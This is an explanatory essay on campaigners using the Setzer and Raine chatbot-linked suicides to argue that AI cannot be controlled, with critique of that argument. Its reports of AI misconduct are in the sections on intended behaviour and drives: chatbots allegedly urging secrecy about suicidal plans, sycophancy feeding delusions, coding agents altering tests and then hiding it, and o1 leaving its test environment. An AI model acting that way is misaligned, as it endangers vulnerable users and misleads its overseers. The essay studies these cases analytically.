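# Chatbot-linked suicides as an argument that AI cannot be controlled

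## The two deaths, the lawsuits and the people who cite them

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. Both families sued. Several campaigners against building more powerful AI cite the deaths as evidence that AI companies cannot make their models behave as intended, and they connect that failure to possible human extinction.

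Both chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The campaigners worry mainly about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at every mental task, and about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Two teenagers' conversations with chatbots are very different from either. Any argument connecting them has to start from what happened in the two cases, and much of that is still only alleged.

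### Sewell Setzer III and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Most of what the public knows about Setzer's last year comes from his mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, and the court papers she filed. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* relays her account that he did well at school and liked sports until 2023. Then he quit the basketball team, his grades fell and he kept to his room. The family found him a tutor and a therapist. Garcia discovered his long exchanges with a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* only after his death. According to the suit, he began using the app in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. Court documents show that he was messaging the chatbot in the moments before he died.

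In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her written statement to a Senate subcommittee, Garcia (2025) alleged that a chatbot engaged her son in sexual roleplay, posed as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said that the platform had no mechanism to protect him or alert an adult when he wrote about suicide, and that the chatbot's final messages urged him on. She had not seen some of his last messages, though her lawyers had, because Character Technologies, the company behind the app, claimed them as trade secrets.

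Garcia sued in October 2024 in the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. Google told the ABA Journal that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. Garcia's claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability, the branch of law that holds manufacturers responsible for dangerous products. A central concept in product liability is the design defect, a flaw in how a product was designed.

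The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead on 21 May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that she treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Her ruling did not decide what the chatbot did to Setzer, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were.

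No jury took up that question. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with the company, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The parties did not disclose the terms. Fortune (2026) described a settlement "in principle" and found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In late February the settlement was still pending and an Orlando law firm was claiming part of the fees, according to the chronology in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Because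 no court made findings of fact, anyone who cites Setzer's death relies on the messages in the court papers and on his mother's testimony.

### Adam Raine and *Raine v. OpenAI*

Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Raine died on 11 April 2025, and his parents found the conversations on his phone afterwards.

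The Raines put the chat logs in evidence and OpenAI relies on the same logs for its defence, so they mainly dispute what the conversations show. The parents allege that ChatGPT's replies "validated, encouraged and assisted" their son's plans, in the words of *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing them. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

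The family sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) sets out seven claims. Two allege defective design and failure to warn under strict product liability, which does not require proof of negligence, and two more make the same allegations as negligence claims. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which lets an estate sue over what the dead person suffered. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines amended their complaint that autumn to allege that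 OpenAI had removed protections before the death, and OpenAI answered in November.

In November 2025 two legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern deaths. In the other three, living plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed them psychologically, and their lawyers assert in the filings that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users. This is often called AI psychosis, which is an informal term, not a diagnosis, for delusions that develop or worsen during long chatbot use.

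Those plaintiffs asked for coordination, a California procedure that puts similar cases from different counties under one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined Raine to eleven other cases and stayed all twelve until a coordination trial judge took over. The stay barred discovery motions and further challenges to the pleadings, so Raine, which was already under way, had to wait for the newer cases.

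At a hearing in July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the new judge to expect the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, described litigation that could last for years. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated lawsuits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Raine is one of them and is still pending. Whether product liability law applies to ChatGPT is undecided. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside that law, while the families say it is a product with design defects. Conway's ruling on Character.AI is relevant, but a Florida federal judge's preliminary decision does not bind a California state court.

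Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), though their complaints allege a variety of illegal conduct, and many of the claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how often such conversations occur. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that roughly 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 0.15 per cent, discuss suicide with it each week, a figure JURIST repeats. The figure does not measure whether the replies helped those users, harmed them or made no difference.

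### How a language model gets its behaviour

In August 2025 OpenAI conceded, in a statement quoted by the ABA Journal, that there had been moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". The way these systems are made helps explain how they can do things their makers did not intend.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer first trains it on text such as books, web pages, forum posts, fiction and computer code. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the fragment that did come next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that fragment more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text, a counsellor's reply as readily as a scene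 from a doomed romance.

The developer next trains the language model on feedback. Usually, people are shown pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. This is largely how a program that continues text becomes an assistant that answers questions, keeps a friendly tone and declines certain requests. It is also a source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it should not. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement for its own sake. This does little damage when a user wants help with a recipe or a cover letter, but a person in despair may need to hear disagreement.

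Finally, the company writes instructions in ordinary prose, which the model receives before each conversation and users normally do not see. These instructions can give the model a name and personality or rule out subjects. On Character.AI, users can create their own characters, so the company does not write every persona on its platform.

No engineer writes code that determines what the model will reply to a particular teenager on a particular night. Soares and Yudkowsky describe this by saying that AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers can still make some replies much more likely than others, and they can add safeguards outside the model. Here, a safeguard means any training, filter, rule or product feature meant to stop a chatbot from causing harm, such as an age limit or a program that scans messages for signs of self-harm. Character.AI did not have to retrain anything when it barred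 under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, whether or not those aims are good. If a company wants long, emotionally absorbing conversations and trains a chatbot that produces them, the chatbot is aligned with the company's aims even if it harms its users. Much of the dispute over the two deaths is about whether the chatbots departed from their developers' aims or caused harm while pursuing them.

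### The people who cite the deaths

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have published the fullest version of the argument that these cases show AI cannot be controlled. Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught researcher, has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s and co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares, a former Google engineer, is its president. For most of its history MIRI did mathematical research on alignment, but it concluded that this research was unlikely to succeed in time and turned mainly to persuading the public and governments.

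In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. They reason that training does not let developers choose the goals an AI ends up with, and that a superintelligence with goals its developers did not intend would have both the means and the incentive to displace humanity. They want an international agreement to stop the race toward such systems, and they treat the chatbot deaths as a small, early sign of the gap between what developers train for and what they get.

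John Sherman, a former television journalist, hosts *For Humanity*, a podcast begun in 2023 that explains the risk of extinction from AI to people with no technical background. He also leads the AI Risk Network, which produces shows on the same theme. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023. Its members protest and lobby for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe.

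The families have asked for other things. Garcia testified in Washington on the day the book came out, and the Raines appeared at the same hearing. Garcia urged senators to preserve state product liability law, bar chatbots from romantic or sensual exchanges with children, require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, and give parents access to their children's data. She called her son's death "completely preventable" and did not mention superintelligence.

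## The argument that nobody intended this behaviour

Eight days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Nate Soares used Adam Raine's death to explain what he and Eliezer Yudkowsky feared. He told the Guardian that driving a teenager to suicide "is not a behaviour the creators wanted" and called the case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if AIs became smarter (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*).

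Yudkowsky made the same point in October 2025 on the podcast of Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist. The computer scientist Cal Newport played the passage in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a critical podcast episode of 3 November. Yudkowsky recalled that a 16-year-old asked ChatGPT whether to leave a sign of his plans where someone might notice it, and that ChatGPT told him to keep the matter between the two of them. "No programmer chose for that to happen," Yudkowsky said, blaming the automatic training process. Klein said he would bet that OpenAI had given ChatGPT specific rules against such advice. By Newport's account, Yudkowsky agreed and said the problem was that OpenAI had tried to set rules and they had not worked.

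Soares has kept using the example. On another podcast, transcribed in Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he described an AI that encouraged a teenager to hide suicidal thoughts from his parents. At Harvard in March 2026, he suggested that ChatGPT had been following a drive to stay in "the same conversational mode" as the user despite strong guardrails, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). These remarks all name Raine or closely match his case. None concerns Sewell Setzer, so whether the argument also fits his death is a separate question.

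### The argument in five steps

A chatbot that talks people into suicide against its programmers' wishes is a failure of alignment, the two authors told Harris (2025), in *Can We Survive AI?*. If the programmers wanted it, the result would be a failure of "niceness" but a success of alignment. The argument therefore depends on what the developers wanted, however terrible the outcome. Put together from their various statements, it runs as follows:

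1. The developers did not want the chatbot to behave this way.
2. The chatbot can explain, when asked, why the behaviour is wrong.
3. The developers tried to stop the behaviour, and it continued.
4. Training therefore gives AI systems drives other than the ones their developers intended.
5. In a superintelligence, even a small gap between the intended drives and the actual ones would be lethal.

By a drive, Soares means that a system acts as if it wants something. He makes no claim about feelings.

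The two deaths give good support to the narrow claim that the developers did not want users to die, since neither family alleges that they did. But Garcia's complaint accuses Character Technologies of having "engineered" her son's dependency on its product. If she is right, the company intended the long romantic conversations, though not his death.

Soares told Mounk that if you show a chatbot the conversation and ask whether this is the right thing to write to a suicidal teenager, it will answer no. Anyone can try this, but it is less clear whether the answer shows that the chatbot knew better during the conversation. A language model's output depends on all the text that precedes it, and a plain question about good practice is very different from a long, intimate conversation. A correct answer to the question shows that the model can produce the right words in that setting, not that anything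 in the model weighed and rejected those words during the conversation.

Allan Brooks became delusional while talking to one chatbot and recovered partly by asking a second, which quickly judged the first one's claims to be groundless. *New York Times* reporters then tested whether the second chatbot could end up behaving like the first, and it did. Soares and Yudkowsky take the case as evidence that a model's knowledge of right and wrong is only loosely connected to its conduct. The case can be described equally well as safety training holding up in short exchanges and weakening in long ones.

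The evidence from the two deaths is mixed on whether the developers tried and failed. A RAND Corporation study in *Psychiatric Services* examined how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about suicide. The chatbots generally refused the highest-risk questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still harm people, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). In the two cases, too, safeguards worked some of the time. OpenAI points to ChatGPT's many referrals to help in Raine's case. Garcia testified that Character.AI had no mechanism to protect her son, but four law professors note in Techdirt's *Human Problems* that, according to her own complaint, the system promptly halted some earlier exchanges about suicide.

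Partial success falls well short of control. But showing that developers tried and failed to remove a behaviour requires evidence that the behaviour appeared, the developers attempted a fix and the behaviour returned. Neither death provides that evidence, and Soares and Yudkowsky turn to a different case for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

They set out the argument most fully in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 page in the online supplement to their book. The page is about delusions and does not discuss Raine or Setzer. It collects press reports of chatbots telling people, for instance, that they were on a messianic mission, had brought the machine to life or should stop taking their medication.

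Soares and Yudkowsky think the cases matter because chatbots fed delusions "while seeming to know better" and while their developers were trying to make them stop. They reject the inference that AI does small harms now and so may do larger ones later. Chatbots also do a lot of good, they write, and have helped to diagnose illnesses that had stumped doctors. Soares told Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that it would be "sort of silly" to argue that AIs are bad because they have had some bad effects.

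Their main example of a failed fix began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended.

OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to its own changes. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its other reward signals. The update also included changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may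 have made the model sycophantic. In its statement of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

On 28 April, OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions, replacing a direction to match the user's tone and "vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It also began withdrawing the update and returning users to an earlier version of the model.

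Soares and Yudkowsky emphasise the rewritten instructions and mention the withdrawal of the faulty version only in a note quoting OpenAI. Soares overstated the case when he told Greenberg that all OpenAI could do was "ask nicely", and that it largely didn't work. OpenAI could also withdraw the faulty version within days, and it did.

Their argument is stronger for the months that followed. Most of the delusion cases they cite came to light well after 28 April. The writer Kaj Sotala showed in an essay that it was still easy in July to draw chatbots into feeding delusions, and ChatGPT was still flattering its users on 19 August. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent in its own tests, on prompts designed to provoke them, so it had reduced the behaviour but not eliminated it.

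Raine died two weeks before the update came out, so it played no part in his conversations, and withdrawing it could not have corrected whatever was wrong with them. Sycophancy may have caused both his case and the GPT-4o episode, but his case was not part of that episode.

The episode also shows that an unintended failure can be preventable. OpenAI did not intend to make the model sycophantic. It had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style and had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, but some still said that the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released the new version anyway because it did well in A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions and compares their reactions. It could have prevented this failure by listening to its testers or by measuring sycophancy before launch, as it later began to do.

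Yudkowsky is right that no programmer chose the reply to Raine, but the same is true of almost any faulty product, since nobody chooses for brakes to fail. AI would be different if developers could not reliably prevent such behaviour even with proper care, and a failure that followed careless testing is weak evidence that they cannot.

Soares and Yudkowsky expect companies to make chatbots feed delusions less often, because the problem is visible and embarrassing, and they would not be surprised to see it mostly solved. They claim that such fixes hide a symptom without removing its cause, so other strange behaviour will appear. Their argument would therefore still stand if the next model stopped feeding delusions, but this also makes it harder to say what evidence would count against it.

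### Drives or a badly chosen reward

The political scientist Yascha Mounk told Soares that the replies to the suicidal teenager could be explained without assuming that the model had developed new drives. Developers train chatbots to please users and give them rules about what they must not write. These aims can conflict when a user is suicidal, and in this case the model gave too much weight to pleasing the teenager. Mounk compared the model to a welfare official caught between helping the person at the counter and following the regulations, who may act inconsistently without secretly wishing to do harm.

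Soares answered that he was alleging only "weird desires for strange proxies", not malice. A proxy here is something that accompanied success during training but wasn't what the developers wanted, such as approval instead of real help. If a welfare official told a suicidal teenager to hide his thoughts from his parents, then explained that the boy seemed to want to hear this, people would suspect at least a peculiar motive.

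The two explanations are closer than they sound. Soares granted that training on thumbs-up ratings may be how GPT-4o came to flatter people, but he argued that the model overshot, producing extreme flattery even though this often earns a thumbs-down. He told Greenberg that the line between the two explanations is blurry because the training data is ambiguous. If none of the people rating answers was close to psychosis, helping users and flattering them would have earned similar ratings, and the model could not have learned from them which one its developers meant.

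Mounk's explanation fits the evidence from April 2025 at least as well as Soares's does. OpenAI had added a reward for user approval and got a model that sought approval. The supplement describes the root problem as "you don't get what you train for", but OpenAI came close to getting exactly what it trained for and then found that it had rewarded the wrong thing.

If a badly chosen reward caused the behaviour, developers can find and correct the reward, though perhaps only after it has hurt someone. If training instead gives a model many drives that only approximate what its developers wanted, retraining just replaces them with other odd drives. Soares gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk thought it too "woke", and after some retraining it began calling itself "MechaHitler".

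Newport rejects the idea that chatbots have drives. He describes a chatbot as a language model plus an ordinary program, written by humans, that calls the model repeatedly to build up a reply. He argues that neither part has intentions or plans, so chatbots are unpredictable, but calling them uncontrollable is misleading. He is right that the Raine and Setzer conversations can be explained without a lasting goal inside the model. But much of the practical worry remains, because he accepts that nobody knows how a model arrives at its predictions and that tuning only partly works, and he wants developers to be careful about what they allow such systems to do.

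The better evidence for drives comes from outside the two cases. Soares cites coding systems that, when told to fix a program, alter the tests that check it. When users object, the systems output an apology but sometimes alter the tests again in a less visible way. He also cites a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve a file from a server that the testers had forgotten to switch on. The model got out of the test environment, started the server and got the file from it. Newport thinks the model was probably reproducing a workaround that appears in many documents online. Either way, the system persisted at a task, which is much closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky fear than a harmful reply in a chat.

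Greenberg raised the objection that chatbots have become much better behaved with each generation. Soares replied that this fits two theories equally well. Either developers are learning to make AIs care about the right things, or the AIs have odd drives that happen to overlap with the right things during training. He said the theories can be told apart only where they predict different behaviour, which is in the edge cases where chatbots go badly wrong.

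This reasoning is sound for comparing two theories, but there are more than two. A harmful reply to a suicidal teenager is evidence for odd drives only to the extent that it is more likely under that theory than under the others. One would also expect such a reply from a badly chosen reward, from safety training that weakens in long conversations, or from a model that failed to recognise the danger. The reply therefore favours Soares's theory over the claim that developers fully control these systems, which hardly anyone defends, but does little to favour it over the other theories.

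Neither death supports the final step, from a small gap to human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky rest it mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sugar, salt and fat, and for a long time those tastes kept people fed and healthy. Then people became capable enough to invent ice cream and birth control, and the gap between what evolution selected for and what people wanted became plain. An AI's odd drives, they argue, might likewise look harmless until it was powerful enough to create new options for itself. It would then use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect, as ants do when builders put up a skyscraper. Mounk objected that humans are thriving despite inventions like ice cream. Soares answered that much of what people value, such as time with friends, also departs from what evolution selected for, and that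 an AI could be just as content with departures that leave no room for humans.

### Causation and the example of "John"

The discussion so far assumes that the chatbots did harm, which some critics think the public has accepted too quickly. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that even specialists predict suicide poorly. The psychiatrist Igor Galynker lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, and none had told him they intended to harm themselves. In one review of the research, about half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. According to the article, there is no evidence that a person's despair would have lifted without the chatbot, though a chatbot can make matters worse by validating hopelessness.

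The prediction problem applies only partly here, because it is worst with people who conceal their intentions, and both boys had written about suicide to a chatbot. It is still relevant to whether a better reply would have saved them, which nobody can know.

The law professors in Techdirt's *Human Problems* add that suicide has no single cause and that the complaint and press reports describe other risk factors in Setzer's life, including anxiety, depression and severe sleep loss. They say a plaintiff may sometimes be able to show that a death would not have happened without the chatbot. But the plaintiff must also show that the link is close enough for the law to recognise, and they expect most such claims to fail that test.

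Setzer's last exchange with the chatbot can be read in more than one way. He wrote about coming home to her, and the character urged him to. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* suggests that the chatbot may have taken this literally, as part of the *Game of Thrones* story they had been playing out. In an earlier exchange that openly discussed suicide, the character pleaded with him not to consider it. Press reports have often quoted one ambiguous line from that message as encouragement and left out the rest. Freethink accepts that the chatbot failed to warn anyone that a teenager was thinking about suicide.

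In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, Soares and Yudkowsky anticipate a similar objection about psychosis, that a few hundred reported cases might be coincidence. They note that around 3 per cent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives and that ChatGPT was approaching 200 million daily users. If those users are typical, about six million of them would have an episode at some point with or without a chatbot.

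They answer with an imaginary man, John, who agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad and that telling a person on the edge of psychosis that they are a genius uncovering cosmic secrets tends to inflame it. Yet he often tells this to friends who are on that edge. John is behaving badly even if every one of those friends would have broken down anyway, and it would be unwise to give him much power, however kind he is to everyone else.

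The reply answers the causation objection because it depends on John's conduct, not on what happened to his friends. It also applies fairly well to Raine's case. If John agreed that a suicidal teenager should confide in his parents and then advised one to keep quiet, that advice would be wrong whether or not it changed anything, and many referrals to a helpline would not make it right. OpenAI can still dispute what the conversations show as a whole, but it cannot rebut this point by saying that Raine's suicidal thoughts began years earlier.

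However, if the argument doesn't depend on whether the chatbot caused the death, a transcript of the same replies to a boy who lived would be equally good evidence about the model. Soares therefore claims more than his argument needs when he says that chatbots drive teenagers to suicide.

The comparison is much weaker for Setzer, because it depends on John understanding what his words are likely to do. If the chatbot's final messages continued a love story, and nothing in its processing connected "home" with death, then it misunderstood what was happening rather than doing something it would have called wrong. That is a serious fault in a product used by 14-year-olds, but a more capable model might well make the mistake less often, and Soares and Yudkowsky need a fault that grows more dangerous as the model becomes more capable.

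## How campaigners use the deaths, and the charge of exploitation

Soares and Yudkowsky limit their claim more carefully than campaigners usually do in podcasts, essays and newsletters. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the harm to vulnerable people tragic but add that it "isn't why we're highlighting this case". They focus instead on the failed attempts to fix the problem. They also don't claim that the chatbots were following a plan, and point out that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

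### From a failed fix to a warning shot

In debates about AI, a warning shot is a limited harm taken as a sign of a much larger one to come. Some people in the industry apparently hope for one. According to the episode summary for The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Sherman in October 2025 that the head of a major AI company saw a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best hope for a good future.

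Sherman's AI Risk Network also produces a Sunday show called *Warning Shots*. The seventh episode, *A Parent's Worst Nightmare*, is about a teenager who confided in ChatGPT and then took his own life. The published summary doesn't name Raine, but its details match his case. It presents the death as "the real-world alignment problem breaking into people's lives" and the tip of the iceberg. "This isn't about one teen," it continues, but about billions of people confiding in AIs that do not share human values.

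The iceberg image encourages readers to infer from small harms now that larger ones will come later, an inference Soares and Yudkowsky reject. More users could mean more deaths, but that is a different danger from an AI that escapes human control. The summary also states as fact that ChatGPT encouraged the boy, which the Raines allege and OpenAI disputes. Its complaint that constant engagement "hooks kids in" may not describe a failure of alignment.

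Setzer seems to have featured little in Sherman's main podcast. From October 2024, when Garcia sued, to May 2026, no episode title or description in the *For Humanity* catalogue mentions him. The catalogue omits episodes 55 and 60, and Sherman may have discussed the case without advertising it. The closest match is a January 2025 episode with Tara Steele, director of the Safe AI for Children Alliance, on deepfakes, other risks to children and human extinction.

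Setzer's death is central to an essay that Miller (2026), the director of PauseAI UK, wrote for a collection on human resilience in the age of AI. Miller begins with the boy's last conversations and says nobody at Character.AI wanted him to die. Developers discover how such systems behave only later, he writes, "often by accident, often too late". He argues that lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity have given companies every reason to stop their chatbots from harming users, yet the harm continues. He asks what hope developers have of controlling an AI more capable than any human if they cannot reliably stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old to kill himself. He warns that "the same flaws that killed him" could cause a catastrophe for civilisation.

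Like Soares and Yudkowsky, Miller starts from the premise that nobody intended the outcome, but he leaves out their claim that the chatbot knew better, which they consider essential. Without that claim, he needs another reason to think that a companion chatbot has the same flaw that would make a superintelligence dangerous, and he gives none. His wording also goes beyond the evidence, because he ignores the other reading of Setzer's last exchange and appears to quote the ambiguous line from an earlier exchange without the character's plea.

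He wants a fairly modest law that would require companies to submit their most advanced models to government safety researchers before release, because voluntary promises have not been enough. He writes that Google and other companies agreed in 2024 to give safety institutes early access to new models, but that Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release in March 2025. Sixty members of Parliament protested, while Google insisted that it had kept its word. People can support such testing without believing that AI might kill everyone. But the law might not have helped Setzer, since a law aimed at the most advanced models might not cover a role-playing app.

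ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly to prevent extinction by superintelligent AI, discussed the subject in its newsletter in December 2025. Its writers, Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti, are more careful than Miller and repeatedly mark the claims in lawsuits as allegations. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or hundreds of thousands of people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because the estimate does not identify a cause, they treat it as a loose upper limit on chatbot-related cases and presume that the real number is much lower.

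In their newsletter, Bilge and Miotti discuss Raine alongside Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive who killed his mother and then himself. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him through a printer. Bilge and Miotti consider several explanations for such cases, including sycophancy learned from user feedback and chatbots treating a real conversation as fiction, but conclude that nobody really knows why they happen.

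The newsletter then connects the cases to superintelligence. It argues that researchers understand too little of what happens inside these models to examine or set their goals, which is close to what Soares and Yudkowsky argue. Bilge and Miotti add that the competition that might lead a company to release a very sycophantic chatbot could also lead it to rush toward superintelligence. This argument does not depend on whether chatbots have drives, and the GPT-4o update supports it, though only as evidence of haste. The newsletter asks readers to write to their lawmakers about the threat from AI, using a tool that takes as little as 17 seconds.

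### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners disagree about how much to talk about such cases at all. Three *For Humanity* episodes from early 2026 deal with the dispute.

In January, Maxime Fournes, the new chief executive of PauseAI Global, discussed strategy with Sherman. The AI Risk Network's summary describes job losses, community disruption and mental health crises among young people as perhaps "the most powerful on-ramps to existential risk awareness". It also lists harm to young people among the movement's "political leverage points". Fournes is therefore among those who would start with present harms, though as a way to raise awareness of existential risk.

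Two other guests that winter gave different reasons for a similar approach. The journalist Jacob Ward argued that talking only about extinction alienates the public. Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry defeat regulation, said that laws and treaties would fail against an industry this rich. He said campaigners should make unsafe AI bad for business, partly through legal liability. On Sparber's view, a wrongful death suit is useful because it costs the company money, regardless of what it shows about alignment.

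At a gathering of PauseAI volunteers in Brussels, Sherman and Max Winga of ControlAI debated whether to talk about extinction directly or "meet people where they are" with harms that are already happening. The podcast episode was released on 15 March. It is unclear from the summary who took which side. Sherman probably argued for present harms, because he told the volunteers that nothing was working fast enough and doubted that laws and treaties alone would save anyone. Winga probably argued for leading with extinction, which is ControlAI's main concern and the subject of an earlier speech of his that the podcast promoted.

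If so, Sherman had moved some way from the premise of his own podcast, which The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* page still describes as "solely about the threat of human extinction". But he still raised the subject. In an episode released in May, he explained extinction risk to Elena Schlossberg, who has campaigned against data centres in Virginia for 12 years, and asked how people at one of her meetings would react to a ten-minute talk on it. She had not heard the argument put that way before. She doubted that AI would become self-aware but thought that its mistakes could end humanity. Her reaction is a small piece of evidence that people who start from a local grievance will listen to the argument about extinction.

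Philip Trippenbach, strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, which runs public campaigns about AI risk, also supported focusing on present harms in an episode released on 28 March. He cited Google search data which, according to the episode's summary, showed searches about AI and extinction being overtaken by searches about AI and jobs, AI and children, and "AI suicide". He wanted different messages for different audiences, and the summary suggests that "this isn't fair" may work better than "we're all going to die". It also presents a case for creating friction over many AI harms to slow development.

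Search data can show what people are curious about, but not what will persuade them. A parent who looks up "AI suicide" may want an age limit on chatbots but not a halt to AI development. The balance may also have changed since March. Six months later, *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who stopped abruptly in the street while reading social media posts about extinction on the way home from her children's school. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that by November the movement was instead arguing about whether to press developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead.

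### The charge of exploitation

Words like "on-ramp" and "leverage" open campaigners to the objection that they are using dead children for their own purposes. Published criticism of this kind is mostly general, and little of it names the people discussed here. In one exception, a commenter in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's interview with Ezra Klein remarked that most people telling the story would at least mention that the boy had died, rather than treat it solely as evidence for an abstract point.

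Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* complains more broadly that the comedian John Oliver and the press in general turn lived experience into "a rhetorical device" and reduce suicide to a single cause. It also criticises Oliver for dwelling on methods of death, which guidance for reporters discourages in order to prevent stigma and imitation. The same criticism applies to Miller and ControlAI, who both give details of method that their arguments do not need.

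The article also warns that if legal risk grows, companies may stop discussing mental health with users at all. Social media companies made conversations about suicide harder to have when they came under similar pressure. In one study, one in eight young people had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and more than 90 per cent of those said it had helped. This is a serious problem for Sparber's strategy, because making conversations with suicidal users expensive could make companies less willing to let chatbots talk to people in distress, without making the technology any easier to control.

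Using a death as evidence is not wrong in itself. Investigators do it after plane crashes without insulting the victims. But anyone who does so has to get the facts right and draw only conclusions the case can support. Miller's essay and the *Warning Shots* summary are open to criticism on both counts.

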